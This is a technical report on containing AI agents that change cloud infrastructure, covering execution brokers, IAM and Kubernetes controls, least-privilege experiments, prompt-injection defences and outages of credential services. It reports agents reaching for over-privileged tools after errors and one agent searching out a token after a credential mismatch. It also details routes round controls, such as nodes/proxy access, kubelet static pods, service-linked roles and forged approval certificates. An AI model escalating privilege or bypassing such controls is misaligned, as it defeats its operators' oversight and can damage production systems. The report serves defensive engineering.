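The proxy has to compare the whole call with the certificate. According to AWS's reference list of permissions, one call can add several inbound rules, so a proxy that checked only the first could let through a second rule that opens every port. A safer proxy would build the call from the certificate and discard the agent's version.

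If no proxy can check the port, the enforceability check fails and the broker refuses before it requests a credential. An agency therefore has to write and maintain checking code for every operation with limits that IAM can't express. The load balancer permission in the benefits agency's applier role would need its own code.

### Drift between approval and execution

An engineer might approve a change on Friday afternoon that the agent doesn't submit until Monday. The broker compares the two states with this condition:

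**Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε**

E is the state recorded at approval, and S is the live state just before execution. Project selects the facts that matter for this change, Distance measures how much those facts differ between E and S, and ε is the largest difference the policy allows. If ε is zero, any difference in those facts stops the change.

He and Yu tested a tolerance of zero while other programs modified the same resources in the background. The broker refused every request whose target had changed, even if only a description or tag was different. These refusals made up 4.2% of requests in their simulated workload. At the same rate, an agency that makes 1,000 changes a day would have to reconsider 42 of them.

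Ignoring cosmetic differences would reduce this number, but someone has to decide which ones are cosmetic. A difference in a description usually is, but a difference in a tag may matter because an organisation's control policy can use a tag to protect the payments system. He and Yu leave each organisation to choose the facts, the tolerance and the way of measuring distance.

Even a strict check can miss a recent change, because AWS and other providers may take a while to show the change everywhere, and the broker may read the old state.

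### Closing the direct route on AWS

None of the eight checks matters if the agent can bypass the broker. He and Yu's AWS deployment uses several layers to prevent this. A permission boundary limits the agent's role to reading and submitting proposals. The organisation's control policy denies high-risk operations to everyone except the broker's role and the sessions it creates. Only the broker may assume the roles that can change production, and it tags each session with details such as the certificate's ID and nonce.

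For the benefits agency, part of the control policy could look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
    "ec2:RevokeSecurityGroupIngress",
    "ec2:ModifySecurityGroupRules"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": [
        "arn:aws-us-gov:iam::111122223333:role/portal-applier",
        "arn:aws-us-gov:iam::111122223333:role/portal-emergency"
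      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The third operation, which is easy to forget, edits existing rules, so an agent that can't add a rule for port 22 could change a port 443 rule to open port 22. Attaching a more open security group to a server has a similar effect but uses a different operation. In an account that runs only the portal, it may be safer to deny everything except a list of permitted reads.

The policy above names roles because tags are weaker evidence. A session tag is just text, and AWS evaluates it the same way as a tag on the role itself. If the policy exempted any caller with a certificate ID in its tags, someone who could tag their own role could make up an ID and get the exemption. An agency that relies on the tags must also stop everyone but the broker from setting them.

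### Identities that the organisation's policy does not reach

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists several exceptions to these organisation-wide denials, including users and roles in the management account, from which an organisation administers its other accounts. An agency should therefore keep agents and production systems out of that account.

Administrators of the management account can also remove the barrier. If one of them switches off this type of policy, AWS detaches every such policy in the organisation, and switching it back on doesn't reattach them. He and Yu treat local administrators as untrusted, but in practice anyone with this power has to be trusted completely.

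Service-linked roles are exempt too. AWS's own services use these roles to work in a customer's account, and AWS can create them in every account of an organisation when the customer lets a service operate across the organisation. For example, AWS's scaling service uses one to remove servers that a group no longer needs. If the control policy stops an agent from terminating servers but lets it set how many the group should run, the agent can lower that number and the scaling service will terminate some of them. The agency has to deny the agent both the operation and the instruction that makes a service perform it.

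The policies also don't apply to identities from accounts outside the organisation. If a storage bucket's own policy lets a supplier's account write to it, the supplier can change files there without going through the broker. The Treasury breach began with a supplier's key, so an agency should review these grants before claiming that only the broker can change production.

The remaining exceptions are minor, such as signing up for a support plan as the root user.

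### The same barrier on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is widely used software that runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. Programs control it by sending requests to a central API server. The server applies access rules to each request and can then pass it to an admission check, a separate program that accepts or rejects the request.

He and Yu use both access rules and an admission check. The access rules let the agent's account read and propose but not create, edit or delete anything in the protected parts of the cluster. Only the broker's account can make those changes. The admission check then rejects any change that doesn't carry the ID and nonce of a valid certificate in the broker's database. Unlike AWS's policies, the check can examine a request's contents, such as which software image an application will run.

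This barrier protects only the API server, and the Kubernetes documentation describes several ways around it. Each machine in a cluster runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the applications assigned to that machine. Someone who can write to a particular folder on the machine can have the kubelet start an application directly, and the application will run even if it fails the admission check. Someone with direct access to the cluster's database can change anything in it without an admission check or an entry in the audit log.

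One route is the permission to "get" a resource called `nodes/proxy`, which looks read-only but also lets its holder run commands in any application container on a machine. An administrator might give it to an observing agent because monitoring tools sometimes need it. An agency should therefore list the agent's read permissions individually, as it did for the AWS observer role, and keep the agent off the cluster's machines.

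### Speed and injected failures

He and Yu wrote the broker in about 4,200 lines of code and ran three copies in a commercial AWS region. They measured each type of change 5,000 times, one request at a time. The Kubernetes change updated an application's settings or number of copies, and the AWS change added a firewall rule.

| Measure | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call without the broker | 12.5 ms | 85 ms |
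| Median delay added by the broker | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Delay that 99% of requests stayed within | 47.1 ms | 284.1 ms |
| Drift check, part of the median delay | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Issuing the credential, part of the median delay | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Peak rate | 820 a second | 240 a second |

He and Yu report that AWS takes 46.7 milliseconds to issue a credential in their tables, but 105.2 in the text. The broker's total delay on AWS is 136.9 milliseconds with the lower figure and about 195 with the higher one, and they give the higher total in their conclusion. They seem to have combined results from two rounds of measurement. Either total is negligible for a firewall change but far too long for software that adjusts network routes thousands of times a second.

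The peak rate on AWS is a limit set by Amazon, which began rejecting requests for new credentials beyond that point. At 240 changes a second, the broker could carry out a busy agency's 1,000 daily changes in just over four seconds. GovCloud's limits and delays may differ.

In the security tests, He and Yu tested the broker against nine kinds of failure, with 1,000 cases of each, and no unsafe change got through. The cases included requests without a valid certificate, requests that didn't match their certificate, reused nonces and firewall rules with the wrong parameters. The researchers also crashed the broker 50 times in the middle of a change. In the 25 crashes that came before the call to the platform, nothing changed. In the others, the broker determined afterwards whether the change had gone through and recorded the result without repeating the change.

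These results are good evidence that the program implements its own checks, but repeating a case 1,000 times adds little because a check that compares two numbers gives the same answer every time. More importantly, the tests don't cover the gap that the broker was designed to close. All nine kinds of failure passed through the broker or affected its connections. None involved an agent calling AWS directly or a thief using a session that the broker had already obtained, although He and Yu list bypass and the misuse of issued credentials among the threats they defend against.

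### A theorem that depends on configuration

He and Yu also offer a proof sketch that agents can't get around the broker. Their theorem states that an untrusted agent can't change production unless four things are true. The request matches a valid certificate that nobody has revoked or used before, the certificate hasn't expired, the live state is within the permitted drift, and the platform or a mandatory proxy can enforce every limit. It rests on these assumptions:

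- No agent, and no program that runs one, has a standing credential that can change production.
- The platform accepts changes only from the broker and the sessions it creates.
- The broker, the approval service's signing key, the revocation service, the records database and the platform's access controls all work correctly.
- The platform or a proxy really does enforce each limit that the broker treats as enforceable.
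- Emergency credentials are separate, and agents can't reach them.

The proof covers each way an agent might succeed separately. In the case of a direct call, the proof has the platform reject the call because it accepts changes only from the broker, which restates the second assumption. The companion paper on certificates uses the same argument, and He and Yu list the same condition first among that paper's assumptions. The other cases follow almost immediately from the eight checks, since a broker that works correctly refuses any request that fails one.

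The theorem's guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on its assumptions. At PocketOS the first assumption was false, because the agent could read a token that could delete volumes, so the theorem would not have applied. Exceptions to AWS's control policies and side routes into Kubernetes can make the second assumption false without anyone noticing.

The theorem is still useful as a list of facts to verify. An agency could log in to the agent's machine, collect every credential it finds there and try each forbidden operation. Many EC2 operations have a dry-run option, which checks whether the caller has permission without making the change. The agency should repeat the test regularly, since one new role or bucket policy can invalidate an earlier result.

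The third assumption also makes the broker an attractive target, because an intruder who controls it can take on every role it uses. He and Yu suggest running it in an isolated environment. An agency could also limit the damage from a break-in by giving each service its own broker, so that the public portal's broker has no access to payments.

### Revocation and sessions that are already open

Revoking a certificate quickly blocks changes that haven't started. Each copy of the broker fetches the current revocation number every five seconds. In He and Yu's tests, the broker stopped accepting revoked certificates after an average of 2.6 seconds and at most 5.2. If a copy loses contact with the revocation service, it uses the last number it received for up to five seconds and then refuses every request. A revoked certificate can therefore still work for a few seconds, which the theorem's wording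 doesn't allow for.

Revocation stops the broker from obtaining new credentials, but it doesn't cancel the ones already issued.

| Progress when someone revokes the approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| Certificate signed, no credential yet | the broker refuses within 5.2 seconds |
| AWS session issued | the session can last for the rest of AWS's 15-minute minimum |
| Kubernetes token issued | the token works until it expires or someone invalidates it |
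| Change made | none, and someone has to reverse the change |

He and Yu argue that the session policy, the tags and the proxy limit what a thief could do with a stolen session. In the firewall example, though, the session policy restricts only the operation and the security group, while the proxy restricts the port. A thief who bypasses the proxy could use the session to open any port in that group to the whole internet.

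The cut-off time from the server termination example would shorten this exposure. A network condition in the session policy could make AWS refuse calls that don't come through the broker's connection. He and Yu suggest such a condition, and an agency should treat it as essential for this type of change.

An administrator can also cut off sessions that are already open. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks all actions by any of a role's sessions that began before a chosen moment. This includes sessions making legitimate changes, and the block also applies to sessions that start in the next 30 seconds or so.

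AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes a more precise method. A caller can attach a label, called a source identity, when it starts a session, and nobody can change the label afterwards. If the broker used the certificate's ID as the label, an administrator could write a policy that blocked only that session. AWS evaluates permissions at every request, so the policy would apply even to a session that was already open, but it may not take effect for a few minutes. Both methods require permission to edit the role's policies, which the agency should give to its security staff, not the broker.

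He and Yu report using Kubernetes tokens that last 60 seconds. Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes* gives a minimum lifetime of ten minutes for tokens of the type they describe, and Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* says a token may last longer than the caller requested. The tokens in the experiment may therefore have lasted longer than 60 seconds.

Kubernetes can end a token early. A program can tie the token to an object in the cluster, and the API server rejects the token once that object no longer exists, according to Kubernetes. The broker could create a small object for each change, tie the token to it, and delete the object as soon as the change is complete.

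### Approved mistakes

The broker can't check whether an approved change is wise, as He and Yu acknowledge. If the approval service signs a certificate for a faulty or malicious proposal, the broker carries out that proposal.

The drift check doesn't help if the original evidence was incomplete, as it was for the server with the monthly payment job. The live check covers the same facts as the certificate and finds no difference, so all eight checks pass and the broker terminates the server.

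An agency could add some protection by giving the proxy a few fixed rules that no certificate can override. For instance, the proxy could refuse to open a remote-access port to the whole internet or to reduce the portal to fewer than two servers. AWS added a similar rule, a minimum-capacity limit, after its 2017 outage. Such rules prevent only the disasters that somebody anticipated, and an engineer with a good reason to break one would need the emergency role. But they work even when the approval service is wrong, provided that different people write them and they don't rely on the same inventory.

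## Experiments on narrowing an agent's permissions to its task

He and Yu's broker enforces the limits in an approved change. They tested it and OpenKedge on simulated changes whose correct outcome they already knew. An agency has to work out those limits itself, often before the agent has chosen how to do the job. Experiments by other research groups give some idea of how well software can work out the limits, and what goes wrong when it grants too much or too little access.

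### A task can have more than one minimum

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. A common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository its user can access. A token that could only read that one repository would suit this task but would be too narrow if the next task were to fix a failing build. Asking the user for permission each time is a weak safeguard, because one company found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

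The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. An agent investigating a slow portal could read the load balancer's statistics or log in to the servers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may need every permission it requests to carry out its plan, even though another plan would require less access.

Some tasks have no single narrowest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analyses the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to the company's office data, had several minimal sets of permissions, each of which allowed operations that the others did not. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Rating permissions by level doesn't settle the choice, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 11 API addresses and another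 that reaches 355. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A system like DTF always produces the same permission from the same proof, but only because someone has already written a policy that picks one of the alternatives.

### Do agents choose the narrower tool?

Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used 544 simulated scenarios to test whether they do. Each scenario offers six tools that can all complete the task, three of which have more power than it needs. The first call to a narrower tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

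Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios while a narrower one was still untried. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in just under 10%. It chose the more powerful tool first in only five cases and turned to it after one or two failures in the other 48. PocketOS's agent similarly went looking for a token after it ran into a credential mismatch.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models with two simple remedies. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after a failure. The other was a label rating each tool's power from 1 to 10. The results below are for Qwen3.5-397B, which used powerful tools prematurely most often among the five larger models.

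| Share of scenarios | No remedy | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying every narrower one | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |

The labels halved premature use of powerful tools, but mostly by making the model try all the narrower tools before it used a powerful one anyway. A second call to any narrower tool would have worked.

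Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It seldom used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually tried each narrower tool once and then stopped to report the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32%. For an agent working on a live benefits system, stopping is often the right decision, though a person then has to take over.

These models are much weaker than the best ones available in December 2026, so the rates may be out of date. Neither remedy restrains an agent that ignores it.

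### AgenTRIM: a filter that changes at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) puts the restriction in software around the agent. Before deployment, it reads the agent's code to list the agent's tools, then runs the agent with a test request for each tool to confirm that the tool exists and check what it does. In 500 test set-ups, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. It labels read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk.

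At each step, AgenTRIM examines the tool calls the agent proposes. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps all its low-risk tools. If they are all high-risk, it keeps only the tools it has just proposed to use. If they are mixed, AgenTRIM postpones the high-risk calls. A separate language model approves or rejects each high-risk call based on a short summary of the task's progress. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked agent can't persuade it directly. However, the summary draws on tool outputs, so instructions hidden in them could still reach the model.

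The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks, such as updating a rent payment, in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software. Its 629 attack cases hide instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. The table gives results for one of five types of attack, called "important instructions", and completion rates when there is no attack. Another type worked better against Llama, and AgenTRIM cut its success rate from 67.6% to 3.5%.

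| Model | Attacks that succeeded: before | After | Tasks completed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 2.3% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% | 4.3% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

The completion rates combine the tasks AgenTRIM spoiled with those it helped, and Betser and colleagues don't count wrongful denials separately. GPT-4o's improvement probably comes largely from the progress summary, which keeps the agent from losing track of its task, because completion fell considerably without it. A much simpler defence that repeats the user's request to the model raised completion to 78.5%, although 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. Completion dropped substantially when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk, so overly strict labels do lead to wrongful denials.

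Most of the attacks that still worked used the same injected instruction, which told the agent to visit a web page. AgenTRIM treats visiting a page as reading, so it never sent those visits to the second model for approval. A cloud agent that can read secrets would have the same weakness unless someone labelled those reads high-risk.

AgenTRIM roughly doubles the running cost and takes about 1.8 times as long. It also leaves the agent's underlying credential unchanged. A command line counts as one tool, however many cloud operations the agent can perform through it, so a team using AgenTRIM would still need to give the agent narrow roles.

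### PAuth: permissions from the wording of a task

AgenTRIM limits which tools an agent may use. PAuth, the system presented in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also restricts the details of each call, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. It derives these details from the user's request.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

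1. The customer signs the request, so the agent can't alter its wording.
2. A language model on each bank's server translates the request into a short program. It sees only the request and a list of available tools, which keeps injected text from other sources away from it.
3. Ordinary code extracts a rule, called a slice, for each call that the bank should expect. Chase's slice allows a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance exceeds $1,000.
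4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which the agent passes on to Chase.
5. Chase checks the signature and accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the customer.

The researchers extended AgentDojo to 100 tasks and tested PAuth with 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing the recipient. PAuth blocked all 634. An ordinary OAuth permission would have allowed any call that kept the permitted operation and changed only its details. The researchers sent the calls directly, without first trying to fool a model, so there is no "before" figure like AgenTRIM's. GPT-4.1 did the translation, and three other models made no errors on the parts of the test set they tried.

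How much work gets blocked depends on how people phrase their requests. In their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through, and all 100 did when the researchers rewrote them to include every detail. The other 29 had left something out or referred to information elsewhere, such as "add her to the necessary channels", so PAuth asked the user about them. Sharma and colleagues count these questions as correct because the requests didn't contain the answers. But an agent that works overnight would have to wait until morning for a reply.

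When PAuth "stopped" a bad call, it asked the user, who could still approve it. The design depends on the model translating correctly and on users reading each task carefully before they sign it. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were favourable, since most were clear and self-contained.

For the payment company's firewall change, this approach could restrict the agent to a specific port and address range, which IAM can't do. Cloud platforms don't run PAuth, but the researchers suggest using a trusted proxy that holds the ordinary tokens and checks each call, much as He and Yu's proxy does.

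### Predicted permissions and generated policies

Many requests are too vague for exact rules. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions a task needs. Noyan trained it on 500 task descriptions from a fictional company and tested it on another 100.

Compared with granting all 15 permissions, fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by the risk of each permission. Adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at comparable settings. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable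 system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be needed. Neither model met both requirements at any setting.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes tests in which even frontier models withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't.

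Someone also has to turn a list of permissions into a policy. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write access policies for 228 real software projects from their code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. A different model then wrote test requests and the expected decision for each. The policies gave the expected decision in 98.2% to 99.6% of tests in the policy language OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar, and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Some mismatches may be errors in the tests, because reviewers confirmed only 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of the tests.

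None of these is AWS's IAM language, so the figures can't be applied directly to cloud roles, but the gap between a valid policy and a correct one probably exists in cloud roles too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), which covers AWS, Microsoft and Google policies, advises checking what a generated policy permits rather than relying on a convincing explanation.

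People often don't keep permissions narrow either. According to *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), 23.3% of about 790 serverless applications (cloud code that runs only when called) had at least one wildcard permission, and only 6.6% had separate policies for individual functions. A policy drafted by a model could therefore improve on current practice if someone tests it before use.

### Servers and sub-agents that bring their own permissions

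An agent's permissions can also grow during a task. The same authorised call might start a server that can read one folder or a server with a much broader role. This is a more general form of the role-passing problem. Creating a sub-agent, account or API key can have the same effect.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose quarantining every new resource so that the agent can't use it. Software then reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do, including through any identity attached to it. A broker activates the resource only if everything the agent could then reach, old and new together, fits within the limits set for the task. If the records are incomplete, the resource stays in quarantine. The agent never receives the new credential, only a reference that it can use through the broker.

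Checking old and new permissions together catches combinations that separate checks would miss. Suppose the limits allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish on the internet, but not both. If the agent can already read sensitive data and then acquires a publishing service, the service stays in quarantine even though it would be acceptable by itself. Similarly, an agent allowed one helper can't get four by registering them under different names. Refunding a purchase doesn't make room for another unless the agent has also lost the access that the refunded purchase provided.

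In tests on prepared sequences of events, the rules accepted all 20 acceptable sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers then ran 18 more cases with the system connected to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The two acceptable cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start.

These results suggest that the rules work as designed, but 20 acceptable sequences are too few to estimate how often real work would get stuck in quarantine. Zhu and Wang also prove several safety properties, assuming that every new resource passes through the broker. An agency would have to verify that assumption for itself, as it would for He and Yu's theorem.

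### Blocked attacks and blocked work

Suppose an agency's agent receives 100,000 legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones over 100 days, and the agency can choose between two filters. These figures are invented.

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests that get through | 20 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The stricter filter stops 19 more attacks and blocks 9,000 more legitimate requests, or about 474 for each extra attack stopped. If staff need five minutes to sort out each blocked request, they spend about 39 hours per extra attack stopped. That time is well spent if the attack could have deleted the benefits database, but not if it could only have restarted a test server. It therefore makes sense to set a different threshold for each kind of operation, as Noyan does by requiring more certainty before the system grants a riskier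 permission.

The stricter filter would also send staff 100 legitimate requests and roughly one attack a day for approval. If staff approved attacks as readily as the coding agent's users approved its prompts, 92 of the 99 blocked attacks would still go ahead. That assumption is pessimistic, but it shows why wrongful denials are a security problem as well as an inconvenience.

A denial could also lead the agent to look for another credential. In the tool-choice experiments, temporary errors made several models more likely to choose more powerful tools, though none of the experiments tested refusals for lack of permission. A refusal that explains which request to make next, and to whom, might reduce that risk.

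### When the request itself is manipulated

A system that derives permissions from a request can be no more reliable than the request. Suppose an outsider files a support ticket that describes a portal fault and says the repair requires access to every security group in the account. If the maintenance agent copies this into its task description, a model that predicts permissions from the description may grant that access. The agent's later calls stay within its permissions, so a filter that checks them against the grant doesn't flag them. Noyan acknowledges that the predictor will grant too much if someone poisons the description.

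PAuth's signature prevents an agent from changing a request after the user signs it, but the agent can still get the user to sign a bad request. If a task refers to an address in a file, the agent can look up the address, put it in the request and highlight it for the user to confirm. An attacker who has edited the file succeeds if the user misses that one wrong address. An agent that starts work when an alarm goes off may have no user to sign the request.

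A fixed upper limit on the agent's role helps because no text can raise it. Recording where the text came from also helps. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should also check whether the content that triggered a call was authorized to trigger it. Under such a rule, an outsider's ticket could describe a fault but couldn't add permissions.

### From office tasks to infrastructure

Permissions are easier to narrow for AgentDojo's tasks than for infrastructure work. A request to pay a bill usually specifies the payee and the amount. But an agent asked to restore a failing portal has to investigate before it knows which operation is needed, so PAuth could derive very little from the original request. The agency could split the job in two, with read-only access for the investigation and a new, exact request for the repair.

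Wrongly denying a permission can also do more harm in infrastructure than in office work. An agent that loses a permission halfway through an office task may leave an email unsent, but one that removes an old firewall rule and then can't add the replacement may take the portal offline. A permission system for infrastructure should check before the first step that the agent has every permission the change requires, including permission to undo it.

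The direct evidence on infrastructure covers only tool choice. Yang and colleagues found that many models did some of their worst work on infrastructure tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, used a more powerful tool too early in 46.4% of them, and in at most 34.9% of tasks in any other field. The difference was smaller when Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test, with an average of 30% for infrastructure and 27% overall. Both results come from the same 56 simulated infrastructure scenarios.

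Ordinary test runs can also miss a filter's errors because they test it only on the calls an agent happens to propose. *Ajar* (2026) describes a way to test other calls, by generating possible calls at each point in a task and comparing the filter's decisions with what the task needs. An agency could do the same with its own completed changes. It would replay each change in a test account, add calls that the change didn't need, and count separately how many necessary calls the filter refused and how many unnecessary ones it allowed.

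## When the service that issues credentials fails

An agency that gives up static keys depends on the service that issues its temporary credentials. Anyone who steals that service's signing key can make valid credentials for as long as other systems trust the key. If the service stops working, agents and engineers may be unable to finish a repair. Microsoft has had a signing key stolen, and both Microsoft and AWS have had outages in the systems that control who can change what.

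### A key from 2016 that still worked

In May and June 2023, intruders used forged Microsoft login tokens to read email at the US State and Commerce departments. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. The board links the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

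Microsoft's identity service signs each login token with a private key, and the mail service checks the signature against a list of public keys. The mail service didn't check whether the identity service had issued the token. Storm-0558 had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own token for any user and open that person's mailbox.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. At customers' request, Microsoft had published the public keys for its consumer and business systems in one list, but it hadn't properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. The mail service therefore accepted a token for a government account even when it was signed with a consumer key. With the key and this flaw, the intruders could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

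Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand. After a major outage linked to that process in 2021, it stopped replacing them, although it had not yet built an automatic method. Staff received no alerts about the age of active keys.

Storm-0558 broke into accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion because it paid for extra logs and had written its own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the intruders got the signing key.

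Microsoft revoked the key, cleared stored data that depended on it and fixed the faulty token check. It also replaced other signing keys, improved its monitoring and gave customers guides about the intrusion. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers go further by replacing keys automatically, perhaps monthly, and using separate keys for each customer. It also recommended a database of every token issued, so that a service could reject any token that wasn't in it. Google already works this way where it can.

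Short-lived tokens would not have stopped this attack, because a forger chooses the expiry time and can always sign another token. Binding tokens to a program's own key, as DPoP does, would not have stopped it either, because a forger can bind them to a key the forger holds.

### Forged approvals

The approval certificates in *Sovereign Execution Broker* have the same weakness. The design assumes that nobody steals the approval service's signing key. A thief who had that key and could reach the broker could write a certificate for almost any change, and it would pass all eight checks, because the signature would be genuine and the thief could fill in the other details to match. The enforceability check would stop only changes that neither the platform nor a proxy can limit.

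The agency would have to replace the public key that every copy of the broker trusts. Raising the revocation number wouldn't help, because the thief could copy the new number into the next forgery.

Forgery would be harder if the broker refused any certificate missing from a database of issued certificates, because the thief would have to break into the database as well. The agency could also regularly compare the broker's record of changes with the approval service's own records. That would reveal a forgery only after the change was made, but it might prevent further forgeries.

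Another option is to require several signatures. In the Distributed Trust Framework (DTF), each evaluator signs its own vote. If the broker checked those signatures itself and the agency stored the keys separately, a thief would need at least four keys to forge a high-risk approval. But each extra check adds another component that must be working before anyone can make a change.

### A key replacement that disrupted Azure Government

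After a replacement of its consumer keys contributed to an outage, Microsoft left the old keys in place. Its automatic replacement of a different key caused another outage on 8 December 2025. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers in all Azure Government regions had trouble managing their resources for just over three hours.

Requests to manage Azure resources pass through a gateway, which uses a key to read its access rules from a database. Staff were supposed to replace this key by hand after moving traffic to another key, but Microsoft had left automatic replacement on by mistake. When the key changed, the gateway could no longer read the rules, so it couldn't check whether requests were allowed.

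Azure's separate cloud in China had failed in the same way earlier that day. Microsoft had created both clouds' keys on the same day in February, with the same wrong setting. According to Microsoft's timelines, engineers identified the cause in China almost five and a half hours before Azure Government's customers had any trouble. Microsoft says it didn't understand the problem well enough to prevent the second failure. A government cloud's separate identity system keeps out a thief with a commercial credential, but it doesn't protect against a mistake the provider repeats in each cloud.

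Two weeks later, Entra's Privileged Identity Management, which gives people roles for a limited time, had errors for more than ten hours. A configuration change had increased the load on the service until it ran out of database connections. Some customers couldn't activate roles or approve colleagues' requests, although retries sometimes worked. Roles that were already active still expired on schedule, so people could lose access and have trouble regaining it.

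### AWS's identity services in October 2025

AWS's long outage that October began when a delayed program left DynamoDB, its database service, without network addresses in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* also reports that STS had errors and delays for two 88-minute periods, from 11:51 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 1:19 am and from 8:31 am to 9:59 am. The second came hours after engineers had repaired the database, when health checks on AWS's load balancers failed.

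Until 1:25 am, many IAM users couldn't sign in to AWS's web console. Customers who managed staff logins through IAM Identity Center in Northern Virginia couldn't use it to sign in. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries with IAM user credentials, because a defect made Redshift look up users' groups through Northern Virginia.

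Credentials on some Redshift machines also expired and didn't renew, so automation tried to replace the machines. AWS was having trouble starting new ones, and the affected clusters stopped answering queries. Staff finished restoring them more than a day after the database had recovered. Automation that waited for the credentials to renew might have done less damage.

AWS's *Global services* explains that an IAM failure in one partition doesn't affect the others, so this outage should not have affected IAM in GovCloud. Within a partition, a single region handles changes to users, roles and policies. If that region fails, administrators may be unable to change permissions, but existing ones keep working because every region checks requests itself. AWS also recommends that programs use STS in their own region, so that they don't depend on another region for credentials.

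### An agent halfway through a repair

A temporary credential keeps working until it expires, even if the AWS Security Token Service (STS) fails, so an agent with a 15-minute session notices the outage when it tries to renew. By then it might have copied half a database or restarted three of six servers. Once the credential expires, AWS may finish an operation it has already accepted, but it refuses the agent's next call.

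The table shows how an 88-minute outage would affect sessions of different lengths. It assumes that the outage starts at a random moment, that the agent renews its session only when it expires, and that STS fails completely, which is worse than what AWS reported.

| Session length | Average time without access | Chance that the session outlasts the outage | Longest a thief could use a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
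| 15 minutes | 80.5 minutes | 0% | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 58 minutes | 0% | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 16 minutes | 63% | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 5 minutes | 88% | 12 hours |

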